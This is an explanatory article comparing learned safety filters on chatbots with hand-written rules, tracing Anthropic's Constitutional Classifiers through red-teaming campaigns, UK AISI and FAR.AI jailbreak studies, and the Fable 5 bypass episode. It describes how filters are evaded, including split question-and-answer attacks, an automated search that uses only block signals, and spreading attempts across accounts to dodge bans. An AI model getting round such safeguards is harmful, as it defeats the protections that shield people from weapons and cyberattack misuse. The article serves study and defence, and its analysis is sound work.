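# Output filters on learned AI models compared with hand-written rules: how well each protects against harm

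## Filters, patches and hand-written rules: what is being compared

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of numbers called weights. Programmers do not choose these weights. A training procedure starts with random values and gradually adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. A program that gets its behaviour this way is called a learned model. Because its developers never wrote the behaviour down, they cannot remove a dangerous part of it by deleting a line, so they add safeguards around the model. Output filters inspect what the model produces and can block or replace it, similar filters inspect what goes in, and patches are changes developers make after they discover a failure.

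Older software relies on hand-written rules, explicit instructions in ordinary code that a person can read, test and sometimes prove correct. Whether output filters or hand-written rules protect people better depends on which harms they have to stop and how one counts their failures.

### Why nobody reads the weights

Developers can print out every weight in their own models but learn almost nothing from the printout about how the models work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks and explains why this is hard. A single neuron, the smallest working unit of a network, often responds to many unrelated things, so it can't be matched to one rule. The network's method may also be very different from a human one. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of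 a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network learned a procedure built on sines and cosines, which specialists had to work hard to find.

That network was a toy model, and according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers have so far dissected only toy models and small fragments of larger ones. The paper adds that the field has no accepted measure of whether an explanation matches the network's actual computation. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, publishes this kind of research in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Its team writes on the front page that, with modern language models, "nobody really knows how they work internally".

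Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but they cannot confirm by inspecting the weights that the refusals cover every case, and they can test only a sample of cases. So they add further layers of protection, hoping that harm will occur only if every layer fails. Security engineers call this defence in depth. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training of the model and offline monitoring alongside its filters.

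The most important of those filters are usually learned models too. A classifier guard is a smaller network trained to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones, and nobody can read its weights either. Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) points out that most such guards return a label or a score with no reasons, so a reviewer can't tell whether the guard recognized a risk or reacted to an accident of the training data. Alibaba's own guard can add an explanation, but it gives its verdict in the first fragment of text it generates and explains afterwards. The explanation may therefore help a reviewer without being the reason for the verdict.

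### One request through a guarded chatbot

Claude Fable 5.2 is a model Anthropic offers to the general public. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check everything the model reads: the user's request, attached files, web search results and stored memory. If someone asks a question about a virus and attaches a research paper, a sentence in the paper can therefore trigger a block.

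If the input passes, the model starts to answer and the checking continues. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one design for this stage, developed at Anthropic. The classifier first assesses the prompt alone. It then assesses the reply in small batches as the model generates it, each time together with the conversation so far, because a reply can look harmless to a reader who hasn't seen the question.

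When no check fires, the user gets the answer. When one fires on a biology request, the system runs the request again on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and notifies the user of the switch. Flagged offensive cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request again. The system stops attempts to extract Fable's hidden reasoning without trying a second model. If the user has turned switching off, a block pauses the conversation.

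The switch makes a mistaken block less of a problem for the user, who still gets an answer, though a weaker one. This makes it easier for a developer to block more broadly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin, in which the classifier blocks some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Looking for flaws in software is a typical borderline case, because defenders and attackers both do it.

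People write rules for these classifiers in a document Anthropic calls a constitution, but the rules do not run as code. Staff turn them into training examples and train the classifier on those. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such patch. The company had launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked. It then rewrote the constitution to allow benign uses, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and tested whether it still caught dangerous material. Switches to the weaker model on biology requests fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anyone at the company can read the constitution, but they have to test the classifier to find out how closely it follows the rules.

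### Three jobs for a hand-written rule

Arguments about "rules versus AI" often run together three quite different uses of rules.

A rule can filter text by comparing characters, for example to block any reply that contains a listed phrase or name. Network security has long used this approach. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), contrasted signatures, which people write in advance to describe known attacks, with anomaly detectors, which in their early forms learned what normal activity looked like. Signatures were expected to catch known attacks quickly, but they struggled with new ones and needed constant updating. Anomaly detectors might catch new attacks, but an attacker could gradually train them to treat his activity as normal.

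A rule can also limit the actions of agents, which are models that can use tools to send email, move money or run programs. Such a rule applies to what the agent is about to do, whatever the wording of the conversation. For instance, it might block any payment above £500 that the account holder hasn't approved. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends checking an agent's planned sequence of actions against a policy and blocking unsafe tool arguments (the values, such as a payee or an amount, that the agent passes to a tool). If every payment goes through the check, the limit holds however persuasive the text that misled the agent, but it doesn't protect against text that is itself harmful.

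Finally, rules can replace the learned model altogether. A tax program calculates what somebody owes with ordinary code, and no prompt can change the calculation. This approach only works for tasks that somebody can write down completely as rules, and nobody has managed that for open-ended conversation.

Evidence about one of these uses is little help in judging the others. For example, a payment limit can be sound even if a child can get round a blocklist.

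### Where the harm comes from

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes misuse, where the user is an adversary; mistakes, where the system causes harm without realising it because the world is complicated; and misalignment, where the AI system is the adversary. Filters also have to deal with prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a financial record. The victim is the user who asked for help with that material.

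Remedies that work against one source of harm can be useless against another. Banning an account stops a malicious user, at least for a while, but after a prompt injection the account belongs to the person who was attacked, so a ban would punish the victim instead of the attacker. When the harm comes from ordinary error, there is no one to ban. For those cases DeepMind suggests measures such as staged deployment and shields that verify that an action is safe before it goes ahead.

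The source of harm also changes what an error rate means. Ordinary use spreads over many inputs, so a filter that fails on one request in 100,000 will fail about that often. But an attacker who finds a request that gets past the filter can send it again, so the failure rate for that attacker may be close to 100%.

### False alarms and misses

A false positive is a harmless request or output that a filter blocks. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful one that it lets through. Making the same filter stricter reduces misses but increases false positives.

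A filter that checks 10 million exchanges and flags 0.05% of them, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured on real traffic, produces 5,000 flags. In a hypothetical case, 10 of the 10 million exchanges are harmful and the filter catches 9 of them.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 4,991 | 9,994,999 | 9,999,990 |
| Total | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

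The filter catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless ones. Even so, only 9 flags in 5,000, or 0.18%, are correct, because harm is so rare. Catching all ten harmful exchanges would raise that figure only to 0.2%. For half the flags to be correct, the filter would have to raise only about nine false alarms in 10 million exchanges.

Axelsson made the same calculation for a computer network with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each break-in leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He worried most about the person on duty, because studies of plant operators suggested to him that people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

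A chatbot filter avoids part of this problem, because software does the blocking and nobody has to read 5,000 alerts first. It wrongly blocks 4,991 harmless exchanges, roughly one in 2,000, which a developer worried about biological weapons may accept. False alarms matter more when a flag leads to something heavier than a block. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends and then bans accounts only after repeated suspicious requests, and has a human review the worst incidents before reporting anyone to the authorities. Repeated flags are better evidence than a single flag, though perhaps not by as much as it seems, because a harmless user such as a toxicologist, who asks about toxins all week, can set off many false alarms.

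The table also includes the one harmful exchange that passed. No real operator has this number, because nobody can count misses in live traffic without another way of finding them. So developers pay people to attack the system and count how often the attacks succeed.

### One attempt in a thousand

The usual summary of such tests is the attack success rate: the share of attack attempts, or of target tasks, in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. Those are two different denominators, and the gap between them can be enormous. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards), give the formula that connects them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

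1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through a filter, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so at least one succeeds about 63% of the time. The attacker's chance of success is roughly 10% with 100 attempts and 95% with 3,000. Two reports could therefore correctly give different attack success rates for the same filter, 0.1% if they measure single attempts and 63% if they measure sets of 1,000.

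Nguyen and colleagues also measured the effect. They gave Llama 2-7B, a small, older open model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no jailbreak. With one attempt per request, none succeeded. With 100 attempts per request, a second model acting as judge counted half the requests as successes. If every request had carried the same risk, that result would imply a success rate of about 0.7% per attempt, and a test of 50 single attempts would find no successes about 70% of the time. The finding needs some caution because some replies were incoherent or irrelevant, and nobody had checked this judge's accuracy. Still, finding no successes with one attempt per request is weak evidence of safety.

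Real attempts are seldom independent, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. An adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes tactics to beat it, learns from each refusal, so p, the chance that each try succeeds, rises. If p starts at one in 1,000 and doubles after every hundred tries, the attacker has a 78% chance of at least one success in 400 tries, compared with 33% if p stays constant. The worst case for the defender is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. An attacker who has one may need very few attempts for the next request.

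Bans make repeated attempts harder. If the developer closes an account after 20 attempts, each account offers only about a 2% chance of success, and the full thousand attempts take 50 accounts. The protection this gives depends on how hard it is to open a new account. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring that difficulty directly. In their proposal, paid attackers keep their accounts, but each ban they would have received adds time to their recorded total. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks.

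Developers can also hinder or discourage repeated attempts to get past their safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse more broadly when the system has flagged a user as potentially high risk, which lowers p for people who keep trying. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model produces any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks. These measures don't affect someone who has downloaded an open model and runs it at home, because that person doesn't need an account with the developer.

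A success rate also depends on who decides what counts as success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons fail because the studies define success differently or measure it badly.

### What an audit of code can find

Code is auditable if a reader can find the rule, work out in advance what it will do with a given input, and trace a bad decision back to the line that caused it. If engineers also have a precise specification of what the system must or must not do, they can sometimes prove mathematically that the program meets it for every allowed input, which is called formal verification. Auditability is a matter of degree, ranging from ten lines that cap a payment, which are easy to check, to a million lines of tangled code that perhaps no one can follow.

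An audit is good at finding code that breaks its specification. Suppose the specification requires approval for every payment above £500, but the programmer forgot about payments in euros. A careful reader may spot the omission, and an attempt to prove that the code meets the specification would fail. But code can meet its specification and still allow harm that the specification doesn't cover. A thief could make twenty payments of £499 without approval, and the proof would still succeed. The Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes, is the gravest example of an incomplete specification among the cases here.

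A definition can be precise and still have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd example, in which undesirable behaviour is any response containing the word "hibiscus". Nguyen and colleagues found a milder form of the same defect in a real rule, which counted an attack as successful whenever the reply contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. For one family of attacks, the success rate was 96.0% under this rule but 2.7% when a judge model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 merely restated the request. The rule had run exactly as written, and because it was short and in plain code, anyone could see why it had gone wrong. Errors in the judge model's scores would be harder to trace.

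## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are the best-documented commercial filters of this kind. Anthropic has published how it builds them, how many people attacked them and how often the attacks worked. Anthropic's staff designed those tests and graded the results, even when the attackers were outsiders competing for prize money. Most of the independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests companies' safeguards by trying to break them.

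### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the method, which starts with a constitution made of two lists of content categories, described in plain English. One list covers forbidden content, such as how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The other covers permitted content that a crude filter might confuse with it, such as high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals.

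Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse, to write examples for each category, because an ordinary Claude would decline to write much of the material. The model writes questions, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any refusals. The team makes more examples by translating these, rewording them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent further attacks, and adds harmless questions collected from contractors so that the training data includes ordinary use.

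To build a classifier, the team trains an existing language model to predict whether examples are labeled harmful or harmless. The 2025 design had two classifiers, one that checked the user's input and one that checked only the model's output. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the full answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold.

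The classifier can depart from the constitution if the model that writes the training examples misinterprets a category, if the examples leave out some kinds of question, or if the classifier learns from them imperfectly. The constitution doesn't include the threshold, which Sharma and colleagues chose by trying many settings and keeping the ones that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Their first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. After the team expanded the list of permitted content, varied the training data more and reset the thresholds, a later set of classifiers for the same kinds of weapon refused about 1.74%.

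### The tests of early 2025

The 2025 paper's main figures are over 3,000 hours of red-teaming (paid attempts to break the system), 0.38% more refusals and 23.7% more computation. These figures describe two different systems.

The red-teaming hours were spent on the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part over two months. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the graders required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best attacker got answers to six questions across all their reports.

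One report at first seemed to succeed on all ten, but this was due to a bug in the software around the classifier, which released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A learned filter still depends on ordinary code to block what it flags. The grading also had weaknesses. Some of the highest-scoring answers gained points simply because they were so long, and Sharma and colleagues think many of them were much less useful than their scores suggest.

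The other two figures come from a second version, which covered only chemical weapons. In the paper, Anthropic tested this version only with automated attacks, and the classifiers cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The 0.38% rise in refusals was measured in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that the difference was not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

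From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and it paid the winners $55,000 in total.

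The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and then retrained the classifiers. Even so, the result showed that the classifiers made a universal jailbreak hard to find but not impossible, since a motivated crowd found one within a week.

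### Judging the question and the answer together

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced a new bug bounty for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public forums. Further testing exposed a weakness in the two-classifier design. The input classifier checked only the question and the output classifier only the answer, so an attacker could try to make each half look harmless by itself.

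Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic responded by running their existing input classifier on both halves of the conversation, as a single "exchange classifier". They needed no new training method.

To compare designs, Anthropic counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half as many per query. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

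These are small numbers. If the two designs were equally strong and each discovery were independent, a split at least this favourable to the new design would still occur about a quarter of the time. The classifiers also guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much. A better reason to expect an improvement is that a classifier that reads both halves of an exchange has information the old ones lacked. The drawback was that the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair it replaced.

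### A cheap check before an expensive one

The next design, a two-stage cascade, reduced that computing overhead by running its larger classifier less often. A smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the larger one, which decides whether to block them.

The smaller classifier uses roughly a third as much compute as the larger one. If a small check takes one unit and a large check takes three, checking 1,000 exchanges with the smaller classifier and sending 100 of them to the larger one takes 1,300 units. Checking all 1,000 with the larger classifier would take 3,000. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one only leads to a second check. But the larger classifier never checks exchanges that the smaller one passes, so it can't catch attacks the smaller one misses. The team therefore set the first threshold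 low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal test data.

Attackers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, nearly the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. The cascade needed 5.4 times less computation, partly because the team had also switched to newer models and made other engineering improvements.

No jailbreak from the bounty programme drew answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. But in a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The figure of 5 in 569,000 therefore measures only how well one group of paid attackers did.

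### A probe on the model's activations

In the cascade, the small classifier used about 77% of the compute because it had to process everything. The final design replaces it with something that needs far less.

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. The model needs them for its next calculations and then normally discards them. A linear probe uses them a second time, to estimate whether the conversation is harmful:

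p(harmful | x₁, …, x_t) = σ(W·ψ_t + b)

Here x₁, …, x_t is the conversation up to token t, and ψ_t is the list of activations at that token, taken from one layer or from all layers joined together. W is a list of weights, one for each activation, and W·ψ_t is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The constant b raises or lowers this sum to give the total z, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of 0 gives 50%, 3 gives about 95% and −3 gives about 5%. Training the probe finds good values for W and b and doesn't change the guarded model.

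Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Many harmful exchanges start innocently, so simple training would push the probe to treat innocent openings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. They also average its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't block an answer. In their tests, the probe missed the most attacks when they left out both changes.

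The probe takes very little compute to run. For an open Google model with 27 billion weights, the team estimates that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe's formula is a weighted sum that fits on one line, but that doesn't make the probe auditable, because the activations are as hard to interpret as the weights. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The paper's measurements support a more modest claim. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe and a separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so together they caught more than either did alone. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific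 requests than the separate classifiers did.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. Anthropic ran a shadow deployment of this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring real conversations without acting on the results. The system flagged 0.05% of them. In a separate campaign of about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

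Cunningham and colleagues compare all four designs, setting the computation of the old pair of classifiers at 100:

| Design | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per million queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% |
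| Probe with classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the final system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 this way adds about 1% to the computation needed. It also reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% in January 2025 to 0.05%, but the final design's rate is slightly higher than those of the two designs before it.

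The evidence on robustness is weaker than the one-line results suggest. If the final design were no stronger than the first, a result at least this good would occur about 15% of the time. Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first design. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 4% or 5% of the time. Anthropic also made the later tests more attractive to attackers by raising the top prize to $35,000 and providing sample questions with the grading criteria. The newer designs are probably harder to break than the first, but these counts don't show by how much.

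### What an evasion costs the attacker

Some ways of getting past a filter also make the model less useful, because it has to work with a contorted request or give a contorted answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two evasions that had worked against the old classifiers. Guessing would score 25%, so the first evasion left the model only slightly better than guessing, and the second left it with about half of its normal advantage over guessing. This loss of accuracy matters a great deal when the user lacks the training to recognise a wrong answer.

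There was already a sign of this in the 2025 red-teaming. When Sharma and colleagues gave a sample of the attackers' prompts to a model with no safety training, only about 16% of them produced an answer detailed enough to count. They think the attackers had reworded their questions so much to get past the classifiers that they were no longer asking for quite the same thing.

However, an attacker can choose the evasion that reduces the model's capability least, and the gap between 32.3% and 49% suggests that less damaging ones exist. UK AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and that they extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model with no safeguards. Some attacks do reduce the model's capability, but a developer can't count on this as a defence against skilled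 attackers.

### An automated attack and the case for watching traffic

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), UK AISI reported that an automated search found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers using only information about whether they blocked each request. The search took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. The jailbreak raised the average score on unseen harmful biology questions from 0% to 25.5%, or to 68% with some basic extra prompting. Anthropic confirmed that this was the first fully automated attack of this kind it knew of, and that the result would have qualified as a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. The method also worked against the input classifier OpenAI used for GPT-5.

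The $330 covers running the search once somebody has built it. UK AISI spent months on the research, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The attack also needed a separate jailbreak, found by a person, to stop Claude itself from refusing, though the institute considers such jailbreaks much easier to find. Constitutional Classifiers are meant to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, and few of those could have built this attack from the published description, which leaves out some details. According to UK AISI's full paper, the targeted system dates from 27 November 2025, a few days before Anthropic began the shadow run of its final, probe-based design, so the test doesn't show whether that design would have stopped the attack.

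The most important caveat is that UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans. It expects that repeated flags would get an ordinary account banned, and the search depended on making a large number of queries. It used 660,000, more than three times as many as the whole red-teaming campaign against the probe-based system. Each of the 660,000 queries cost about a twentieth of a cent.

UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will stop attacks like this one, and it advises developers to also monitor patterns across many interactions. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time evaluates the 600,000th suspicious request the same way as the first, whereas a system that counts flags over time would detect the search long before it finished.

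The counting can be done with a short hand-written rule that anyone can check, which makes up for a weakness in the learned filter. Suppose a developer reviews any account with five or more flags in a month, and the classifier flags 0.05% of harmless requests. A harmless user who sends 1,000 requests a month would get about one false flag every two months. If the flags were independent, about one such user in 6,000 would reach five in a given month. Real flags cluster on certain users, so the true figure would be higher. An attacker can respond by spreading the search over many accounts, so the developer also has to spot accounts that behave alike.

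According to UK AISI, both companies developed measures against this particular attack before the institute published its findings. OpenAI has since moved towards broader monitoring. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes making its safeguards better at using context from several conversations, and giving its monitoring systems a wider view of users the company considers high-risk.

### How long a jailbreak takes

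UK AISI also records how long its experts need to break each system. Its December 2025 report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on biological misuse in the first system. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort. The institute credits extra layers of protection, including Constitutional Classifiers, for progress of this kind.

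That comparison covers two systems, and the institute's other results vary widely. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a leader of the institute's attack team, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. In a public competition that his team helped run, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, so Davies attributes the progress to deliberate investment by developers. This fits the design of Anthropic's classifiers, which cover a narrow set of weapons and leave other harms to the model's own training.

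The hours also depend on how much access the testers have. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, let the institute read its monitoring models' reasoning, and switched off some protections during testing. An equally skilled tester without this access would probably need longer, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer.

The 2026 figures concern cybersecurity, so they don't directly extend the biology comparison. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI later updated its safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final version.

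For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security company that cites OpenAI's safety documentation. These jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking tests. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks testers reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

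FAR.AI, an independent research nonprofit, measures the difficulty of jailbreaking a model in money instead of hours. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and estimated how much an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $24 in the cheapest domain, and finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and it estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

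These results are consistent with UK AISI's success against GPT-5.6. FAR.AI automatically recombined known techniques, as a low-effort attacker might, while UK AISI's experts could study each refusal and invent new ones. FAR.AI warns that for some models, an attacker with expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Its $14,000 figure also can't be compared with UK AISI's $330, which leaves out the months of work that came first. The best classifier guards now stop people who reuse published jailbreaks, at least in the domains their developers have chosen to defend, and experts need hours or days to get past them.

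## Claude Fable 5: repairing a filter after a reported bypass

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it switched the model off for everyone, because Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass the filters and the US government had restricted access. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July with a new classifier. Few developers have described how they repaired a learned filter in this much detail, although nearly all the measurements are Anthropic's own.

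### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model at the time, and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities in its weights, so only its safeguards keep the public from using them.

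SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed a jailbreak almost at once, posting screenshots of what looked like Fable answering questions on cybersecurity, explosives and other sensitive subjects. Anthropic replied that the hacker had only bypassed the model's own refusals, which leaves the separate classifiers running. It added that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable, and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

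The Amazon report had much larger consequences. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

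The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

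On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had done so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

### What the bypass obtained

The Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

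Anthropic shared the researchers' paper with Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested Fable on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused their first request but complied with later ones, which Moussouris considers ordinary defensive work. She says the end product was scripts for testing repairs, which the researchers assembled by hand in several steps.

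One way to check that a repair works is to try the attack it should stop. The same code can therefore be both a script for testing the repair and code showing how to exploit the flaw, though the first description sounds more innocent.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models. Fortune (2026) reports, from Moussouris's account, that the bypass also did not unlock the ability that had made Mythos notable, finding several vulnerabilities and chaining them into an attack without human help.

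These comparisons show that weaker models could also find the flaws described in the Amazon paper. They don't show how difficult a flaw Fable would have found if someone had used the same technique on other code. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its announcement gives no results for harder code.

### The safety margin and three sizes of jailbreak

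Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and gives its classifiers a different aim for each. Two of the categories cover dual-use work, which helps both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
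| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The blocked requests in the last two rows make up the safety margin. As an invented example, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for risk, and most harmful requests score above 70. If the developer blocks everything above 70, a harmful request that scores 65 gets through. Lowering the threshold to 40 stops that request, along with every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70. It also makes evasion harder, because an attacker disguising a request that scores 80 has to lower the score by 40 points instead of 10.

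For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin larger than in any earlier launch. It expected the extra false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

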